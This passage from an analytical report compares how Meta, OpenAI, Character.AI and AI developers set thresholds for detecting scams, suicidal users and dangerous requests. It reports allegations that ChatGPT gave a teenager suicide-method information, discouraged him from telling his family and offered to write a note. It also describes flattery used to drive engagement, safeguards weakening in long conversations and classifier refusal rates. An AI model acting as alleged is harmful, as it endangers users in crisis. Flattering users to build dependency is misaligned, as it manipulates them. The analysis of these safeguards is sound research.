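A higher price has advantages over a ban because it can rise with the level of suspicion and lets a wrongly suspected business keep advertising. According to Meta, tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

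But the worst advertisers may be the best able to afford the penalty. Suppose $1 of advertising earns an honest shop $1.20, after paying for the goods, and earns a scammer $3. If Meta raises the price of that advertising to $1.50, the shop loses 30 cents and has to stop, while the scammer still makes $1.50. The penalty would then drive out honest shops flagged by mistake before it drove out scammers.

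Meta also used the penalty on advertisers it had strong evidence against. It found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, whose listed headquarters turned out not to exist.

### What happened when Meta tried harder in China

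Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. Chinese companies can't reach users at home through Facebook but can advertise abroad, and they spent over $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

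According to a document from late 2024, Meta then asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but instead told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

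In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. Most of the spending came through large advertising agencies. When Meta's software flags ads from these agencies, Meta leaves them up until a person has reviewed them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Meta says these figures weren't final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

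### Meta's reply and what outsiders can check

Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He disputed what the 10.1% estimate and the 0.15% figure meant, but didn't deny that they existed. He also rejected a strategy document's statement that leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

| Meta's reply | What would settle it |
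|---|---|
| The 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads, and the true share is lower. | A corrected figure, which Meta declined to give |
| Meta made the estimate to validate planned spending against fraud, and then did that spending. | Budgets and staffing for each team |
| The 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. | The full document, and any cases in which the team exceeded the figure |
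| Higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive. | The results of Meta's tests |
| User reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months. | An independent count of scam ads over the same period |
| Meta removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025, up to early November. | The number that it missed |

Outsiders can't check any of these replies without Meta's data. The last two would be weak evidence even if accurate, because removals rise when scammers submit more ads, and users may stop reporting scams if reporting seems pointless. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

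Outsiders can confirm from Meta's accounts that 10% of its 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion. Meta also says in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that action against illicit advertising reduces its revenue and may do so materially.

Anyone can also test the system by buying an ad. Horwitz, one of the two journalists, placed ads that promised a return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 people saw them. Meta's AI tools suggested more enticing text. The European consumer organisation BEUC instead flagged ads as illegal. In BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, the organisation's director says that Meta "rejected" nearly 43% of them, apparently meaning that it left those ads online.

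Meta's public Ad Library, a searchable database of its ads, should be the best source on scam ads, but Meta has made it less reliable. When Japanese regulators used it to look for scams, Meta staff repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. The staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replies that the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms, so users benefited. That is true of those ads, but deleting the ones regulators were likely to find makes the rest of the platform look cleaner than it is.

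### The price of ignoring scams

Meta's staff compared the revenue from scams with the likely fines, much as the earlier threshold formula would predict. They expected penalties of up to $1 billion. A November 2024 document noted that the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

In 2024, Taiwanese regulators required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. The government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it also introduced its own ad-scanning AI and a complaints portal. In Meta's tests, verification alone cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

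When Meta's system couldn't show a scam ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Much of the harm moved to those countries, and Meta kept much of the revenue. By contrast, a gambling operator that turns away a problem gambler loses the revenue, though the gambler may go to another operator.

Verifying advertisers everywhere would avoid this. Meta estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, lost from advertisers it would have to block. It planned to announce such a policy in 2025 and then cancelled. It has since moved in that direction. According to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), a regional policy director said in November 2026 that half of Meta's advertisers were verified and the target was 90%. Google had passed 90% by 2025.

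### Letters, lawsuits and regulators

Soon after the reporting, Blumenthal and Hawley (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate and make Meta give up any profits from fraudulent ads. According to HotHardware's *Meta Faces Scrutiny As Senators Link Facebook & Instagram To Billions*, Stone called the senators' claims "exaggerated and wrong". In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of House members, wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the "very high risk certainty thresholds" and ask for data on staffing and complaints.

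The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County, California, in May. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) describes the revenue guardrail as a deliberate policy to maintain Meta's income from scams. The county bases its allegations on its lawyers' investigation and public documents, including Reuters' articles, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm the figures. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scams. It wants penalties, refunds, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor, according to Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026).

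These cases may fail. Meta's main defence is Section 230, a law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). A federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" in a suit by two finance professionals whom scammers had impersonated, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Santa Clara and Rhode Island try to get around the defence by alleging that Meta's AI tools helped create the ads. If one of the cases survives, the plaintiffs could demand the documents behind the 95% threshold and the 0.15% cap.

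The FTC began considering new rules in September 2026. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that ad tools let technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

The European Union has gone furthest. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It criticised Meta's detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams, and suggested that Meta verify advertisers. The announcement doesn't mention a ban threshold or a revenue limit. Stone answered, "We flat out reject this", and said Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them without a user report (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions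 of scam ads on Facebook*, 2026).

The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That is 12 times the penalties Meta's staff had expected, and more than Meta was earning in a year from high-risk scam ads.

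## How chatbot companies detect users in distress

Chatbot companies can look for signs of harm in users' messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

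### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of distress. Its test scores compare the August 2025 version of the GPT-5 model with an update. OpenAI released the update on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor responses | Test score before and after |
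|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50%, 97% |

Some people are counted in more than one row. The 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which the 0.15% figure for users excludes.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like and how ChatGPT should respond, had outside clinicians review them, and applied them to real conversations. The company calls the results initial estimates that may change materially, because small differences in method matter a lot when counting something rare. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the system finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would report 0.15%,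 three times the true figure. The estimate could also be too low, since many people hide such thoughts or only hint at them.

The "fall in poor responses" is the estimated reduction, based on real conversations, in replies that don't fully follow OpenAI's guides. OpenAI didn't publish the rates themselves, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores come from software that graded more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists also found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the answers, so experts often differ on what ChatGPT should write to someone in crisis.

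All of this measures ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has not shown that fewer users came to harm. A good reply doesn't prove that, just as a well-written e-mail to a gambler doesn't prove that the gambler has cut down.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it gave no new estimates of how many users are in distress. At the October rate, about 1.35 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning.

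### The flags in Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, contains the most detailed public account, untested in court, of what a chatbot company's detection system may have picked up about one user.

Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software estimated the probability that each message contained self-harm content. The software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age. The complaint alleges that OpenAI never ended any of his conversations, although ChatGPT routinely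 refuses requests for copyrighted text.

It is unclear from the complaint whether these scores come from OpenAI's logs or whether the family's lawyers ran the messages through the moderation software later. If the lawyers did, the scores show what the software could detect, but not what information OpenAI had at the time.

If OpenAI did have the scores, a badly chosen threshold can't fully explain why it didn't step in, because even a threshold of 90% would have caught 23 messages. The complaint describes a system whose scores didn't trigger any strong action, much as Betfair's software could rate a customer every day and send only e-mails.

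The software may also have assessed messages one at a time when it should have looked at the whole conversation. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If half were his, 20 flags in a week would be about 1% of what he wrote. Most of his messages would look ordinary if judged separately, but the rise from two or three flags a week to 20 is alarming. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns. Detection also failed outright at least once, when the software gave the last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, a 0% score for self-harm. The photograph was closely related to what he had been writing about for weeks.

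The family also alleges that changes to OpenAI's rules for the model removed safeguards that would have stopped the conversations (Ostrovsky, 2025). At first, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the complaint alleges, OpenAI instructed it to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead.

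There is a reasonable case for the 2024 rule, since a person who confides a suicidal thought and gets a flat refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. But listening to someone doesn't require answering every question they ask. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help write a suicide note. If that is true, OpenAI could have prevented the worst of it by making the model reliably refuse those requests, without ending any conversation or contacting anyone.

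### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that he told it people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times.

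Both sides' numbers could be right, since ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times and also given dangerous answers in between. But repeating a suggestion that someone keeps ignoring is weak evidence that a company protected them, as with DraftKings' messages to the bettor Joe Early. After 20 referrals, OpenAI had good reason to think that another would not work.

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safety measures, according to heise online's *OpenAI*. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint's excerpts are selective and that it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The full transcripts would help settle how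 often ChatGPT gave good advice and what it wrote right after.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also admitted that it had failed to block some content, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It said it was adjusting the thresholds but did not give the old or new values.

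According to the complaint, GPT-4o handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly in OpenAI's tests when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when the tests used several rounds of conversation. An operator that tests its detector on one day's bets would have a similar problem, because the harm builds up over weeks.

### The state of the litigation

A San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others in February 2026 and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves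 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death or whether OpenAI should have intervened. The litigation could last for years.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more followed on October 14. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to increase use and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas alleges that ChatGPT is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

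### Whether distress is profitable

A gambling operator earns more when a customer loses more, whereas most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much they write. Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month in the United States. If each reply cost OpenAI half a cent (an invented figure) and he received 325 a day, serving him would have cost about $49 a month, so on his subscription alone OpenAI would have been better off if he had written less.

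So the revenue given up by helping a distressed user, m_H in the earlier formula, may be close to zero or even negative. Nobody has published evidence that a small group of people in distress supplies a large part of OpenAI's revenue, as problem gamblers do for gambling companies.

OpenAI still benefits from heavy use. People who rely on a chatbot are less likely to cancel or switch to a rival, and investors value a company partly by how many people use it and how often. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and flattery to create dependency, and links these features to the rise in the company's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. The same features also make a chatbot more useful or pleasant for people who aren't in distress, so they don't prove that OpenAI intended to create dependency. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early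 2026, which ties its income more closely to use, although it said it would keep them away from conversations about mental health.

The best evidence on engagement targets comes from The New York Times's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (November 2025). In spring 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had made test users more likely to return each day, even though staff who checked its tone had found it too flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had written in August that it did not judge success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people came back.

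A company can pursue a target for daily users without exploiting people in distress, but the target makes any safeguard that annoys ordinary users look expensive. In the formula, m_N is the revenue lost by intervening on someone who is fine, and it probably matters more to OpenAI than m_H does. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and that the company would relax the restrictions. A gambling operator may hesitate to act on a correct flag because the customer is valuable, whereas OpenAI has more reason to hesitate because the flag may be wrong.

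Lawsuits raise F, the penalty for doing nothing, but they may also punish a company for what its detectors find. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company that scores every message will find that argument harder to make as its detection improves, a problem British gambling operators share.

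### From better replies to parental alerts

OpenAI introduced most of its stronger measures after the Raines sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that the company announced a week after the suit. When OpenAI detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a slower "reasoning" model that follows safety rules more consistently. This intervention is promising because it requires only some computing and a short wait, and a user flagged by mistake gets a more careful answer. OpenAI can therefore set a low threshold for using it.

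Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI thinks the teenager may be in serious distress. OpenAI said at the launch that a small team of trained people would review such cases before alerting anyone. This does much more than give the teenager a hotline number, because another person finds out. But it protects only teenagers whose parents know they use ChatGPT and have linked the accounts. In its February update, OpenAI called families' use of the controls "encouraging" but didn't publish how many teenagers had linked accounts, how many alerts it had sent or how many were right.

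In January 2026, OpenAI also began using an age-prediction model, which estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies its stricter settings for teenagers. This adds a second classifier with its own errors. Teenagers misclassified as adults lose protection without knowing it, and adults given the teenage settings have to submit a selfie or an identity document to remove them.

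OpenAI said in February that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. Since users choose the contact in advance, this avoids much of the privacy problem. But as with deposit limits, people who are doing well may be more likely to sign up than those who will need it.

OpenAI could test some of these measures without denying anyone help. It could randomly give each user in distress one of two forms of help that experts consider equally good, such as a hotline number or an offer to start the call, and then ask those who agree to a follow-up whether they contacted anyone.

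### The case against stronger intervention

People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If they learn that a dark remark may prompt a call to their parents or the police, some will stop confiding or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. An alert can also put the user in danger, because a teenager's distress may come from a violent parent, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need"*.

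Human review reduces false alerts, but it means strangers read intimate conversations. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, doubts that AI is subtle enough to recognise psychological distress, but also says human moderation raises privacy concerns. Two OpenAI users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies read millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI can therefore expect privacy lawsuits from users as well as lawsuits from families who say it ignored a relative's messages.

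False alarms strengthen the objection. OpenAI itself compares detecting users in distress to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million weekly users are at risk and the system catches 90% of them.

| Specificity | People flagged each week | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.1 million | 12% | 18,900 |
| 99.9% | 1.9 million | 57% | 3,900 |

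The last column assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each person and works 40 hours a week. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, far higher than any published gambling model has achieved, OpenAI would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week. Many would be novelists, nurses, students or people grieving for someone.

This is a strong argument against alerting a third party about every flagged user, but a much weaker one against lighter steps. OpenAI can switch to a safer model, stop flattering the user and refuse dangerous requests without anyone else reading the conversation. It could also reserve human review for people with many high scores over several weeks, which would sharply reduce the number of reviewers needed. By the complaint's figures, Adam would have ranked near the top of that group.

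### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, faced the first major American lawsuit of this kind. A mother sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) adds that the court treated the app as a product, which lets families argue that its design was defective. These rulings allowed the case to go ahead but did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI agreed to settle cases involving teenagers in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide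 Lawsuits Against OpenAI*.

People use companion services for company, so these services depend on emotional attachment more directly than ChatGPT does. Character.AI still barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The timing doesn't show that the lawsuits or the ban caused the bankruptcy.

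Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthened the privacy objection, because users' conversations became assets the company could sell. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot (November 2026). A buyer has since won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in December that the sale would include adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

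### What New York and California require

Two states require companies that offer companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. Both laws apply to systems that can keep up a relationship with a person over time. Whether the laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT depends on how courts read the definitions.

| | New York | California (SB 243, as enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
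| Main duty | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Keep and publish a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service |
| Regular report | None | Yearly, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

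A company's report to California must include the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them in harmful ways. The report may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data on its website.

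Neither law sets a threshold or a minimum sensitivity, and neither requires a company to involve another person. A company can comply by giving a referral in the chat, the cheapest intervention available. But California requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, which could allow the state to challenge a very poor detector.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved, or because the chatbot repeats the hotline number in every reply. A company that misses more people in distress will also report fewer referrals, a weakness Kindred's figure shares. The law counts notifications instead of people, so one user referred to a crisis line 100 times in a year would add 100 to the total, whether or not they ever called.

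## What the gambling record implies for AI developers' own safety classifiers

AI developers use software called safety classifiers to screen their models' conversations for dangerous content, such as help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A classifier scores each exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, the developer blocks the answer or flags it for further checks. Like a gambling operator, the developer builds the detector, sets the threshold and measures the results. Unlike the operator, which profits from harmed gamblers, the developer earns almost no revenue from people who want to build weapons.

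### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more conversations refused, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

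*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that use less compute. The latest system quickly scores every exchange using the model's internal activity. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a separate classifier and combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% |
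| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Latest system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the latest one adds less than 1%.

When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of queries. The new design's refusal rate is 0.05%, a like-for-like reduction of about a third. The paper compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but the rest of that difference may come from a different threshold or from counting queries instead of whole conversations.

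The 0.05% also includes correct refusals. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches every dangerous query, then out of a million queries it refuses 10 dangerous ones and 490 legitimate ones. The people who asked the legitimate ones are unlikely to be typical users. If 1% of queries concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, the classifier refuses one biology question in 20.

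OpenAI also screens in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first is a fast model that checks whether the content is about biology.

### A threshold set by a budget for refusals

Cunningham and colleagues typically set their main thresholds at the score where a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They didn't choose these thresholds by weighing the harm of a missed request against the harm of a wrong refusal. The number of dangerous requests that get through depends on how well the classifier detects them at that threshold.

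A refusal budget resembles Meta's cap on the revenue its scam team could give up, but it does less damage. Meta's cap counted revenue from real scammers, so even a perfect detector would soon have reached it. Dangerous requests to a chatbot are presumably so rare that refusing them uses little of the budget. In the example above, a perfect classifier would use 1% of it. An AI developer can therefore catch more dangerous requests by improving its classifier, without refusing more people.

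In one of their designs, the researchers used a first stage that needs little computing and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful test examples. This sent about 10% of all traffic to the better classifier. That was acceptable because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, and the user never notices.

### Revenue from dangerous users

In the earlier threshold formula, m_H is the revenue a company loses by acting on a correct flag. For a weapons request it is near zero, and so is k, the cost of contact, because blocking is automatic. The developer therefore blocks a request when

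p > m_N ÷ (F + m_N)

where p is the probability that the request is dangerous, m_N is the revenue lost by refusing a harmless one and F is the penalty the developer expects to avoid by blocking a dangerous one.

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the developer 10 cents on average, because a few annoyed customers cancel, and F, its cost from answering a dangerous request, is $1,000. The developer would then block any request with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. With these costs, it would never knowingly help someone build a weapon, whereas a gambling operator can profit from ignoring a customer even when the harm is certain.

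The developer's threshold can still differ from the public's, because F may be much smaller than the harm. A company can't lose more than it owns, however many people die, and it may lose nothing if nobody traces the weapon back to its model. If blocking a dangerous request prevents $10,000 of harm on average, and a wrong refusal costs the user 10 cents, the public would want a threshold of about one in 100,000, ten times stricter than the developer's.

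But a wrong refusal may cost the user much more than it costs the company. If it costs a vaccine researcher $5 worth of work, the public's threshold is about one in 2,000, and the developer is too strict. The formula predicts that a profit-seeking company will intervene too little on gambling, but the company could err in either direction on weapons requests.

Competition pushes developers towards leniency. If a refused customer can get the answer from a rival, m_N might be $1 instead of 10 cents, and the developer's threshold rises to one in 1,000. Users can also switch to a downloaded model with no classifier, much as gamblers can switch to an unlicensed site.

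Revenue matters more for cyberattacks, because attackers who automate their work may buy a lot of computing. Security companies that test their clients' defences make many of the same requests, and if a classifier flags one of a developer's largest business customers, m_H could be the whole contract. Meta tolerated hundreds of strikes against some high-value advertisers, so it is worth checking whether AI developers treat large and small accounts alike when they have the same score. The gambling analogy is also close for users who come to depend on a chatbot, to the extent that their heavy use is valuable to the company.

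### Who measures the harm

A gambling operator can at least ask its customers whether they have a gambling problem, but an AI developer cannot expect an honest answer if it asks users whether they are planning an attack. Successful attacks are also too rare to train a model on. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations, using written rules about which content is harmful. The company therefore both defines harm and chooses the threshold for flagging it.

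However, outsiders can test these classifiers more easily than a gambling operator's. Anyone with an account can send a question and see whether the model answers, whereas someone testing a gambling operator's classifier would have to lose real money. Cunningham and colleagues thank government AI institutes in Britain and the United States for testing versions of their system.

Developers also have reasons to be strict that gambling operators mostly lack. A company whose model helped cause mass deaths would face lawsuits, new laws and perhaps the end of its business. Some AI developers also describe safety as part of their mission, and employees who joined for that reason may leave if the company neglects it. Kindred's missed target showed that stated aims are weak evidence, and what a company gives up for safety is a better guide. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026)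 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, just as British gambling operators gave up revenue after the fines began.

### Remedies that gambling has tried

France offers the strongest argument for giving a regulator its own data and threshold. French operators identified almost three times as many problem gamblers in 2025 as in 2024, while the regulator was preparing an algorithm to check their counts. A similar check on chatbots would mean sending the government everyone's private conversations, which are far more revealing than a list of bets.

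A regulator could get much of the benefit from its own test questions. It might require a classifier to refuse no more than 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations and at least 95% of a secret set of dangerous requests. Publishing both results would stop a developer from improving one at the expense of the other. The regulator would have to replace the questions regularly so that developers couldn't tune their classifiers to pass.

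Kindred's figures are a reason not to rely on counts of flags. A falling refusal rate can mean that a classifier makes fewer mistakes or that it misses more. If a classifier stops checking some of the traffic, refusals fall, which looks like an improvement. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised an assessment of chemical and biological risk because of it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did not have to publish this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he expected mistakes at least as bad but did not expect the company to reveal them all.

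Better measures would include the share of refusals that experts consider mistaken, and cases of misuse that police or other companies trace back to the model. A count of disasters would be much less useful, because a developer whose model had a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year would still have a 60% chance of reporting none for ten years.

Randomised trials are harder to use here than in gambling, because no developer should answer a random selection of weapons requests to measure the resulting harm. But a developer could apply a slightly stricter threshold to a random half of its customers and compare cancellations and complaints between the two halves. This would measure m_N, the cost that makes strict thresholds unattractive. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its latest classifier on real traffic with blocking turned off. This measured how often the classifier would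 refuse, but not how customers would react.

To estimate what a classifier misses, a developer could send a sample of answered conversations to human experts. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none, so the developer should draw most of the sample from conversations that scored just below the threshold.

Companies could also keep the people who set thresholds away from revenue targets, which Meta did not do. The best evidence for this separation comes from credit rating agencies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one agency that judged the same complex debt products. The internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.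 The comparison wasn't randomised, and an accurate team helps little if its managers can overrule it. AI developers would also need someone to count wrong refusals as harm to users, not only as lost sales.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

How much an independent audit helps depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

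Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor every year, who visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

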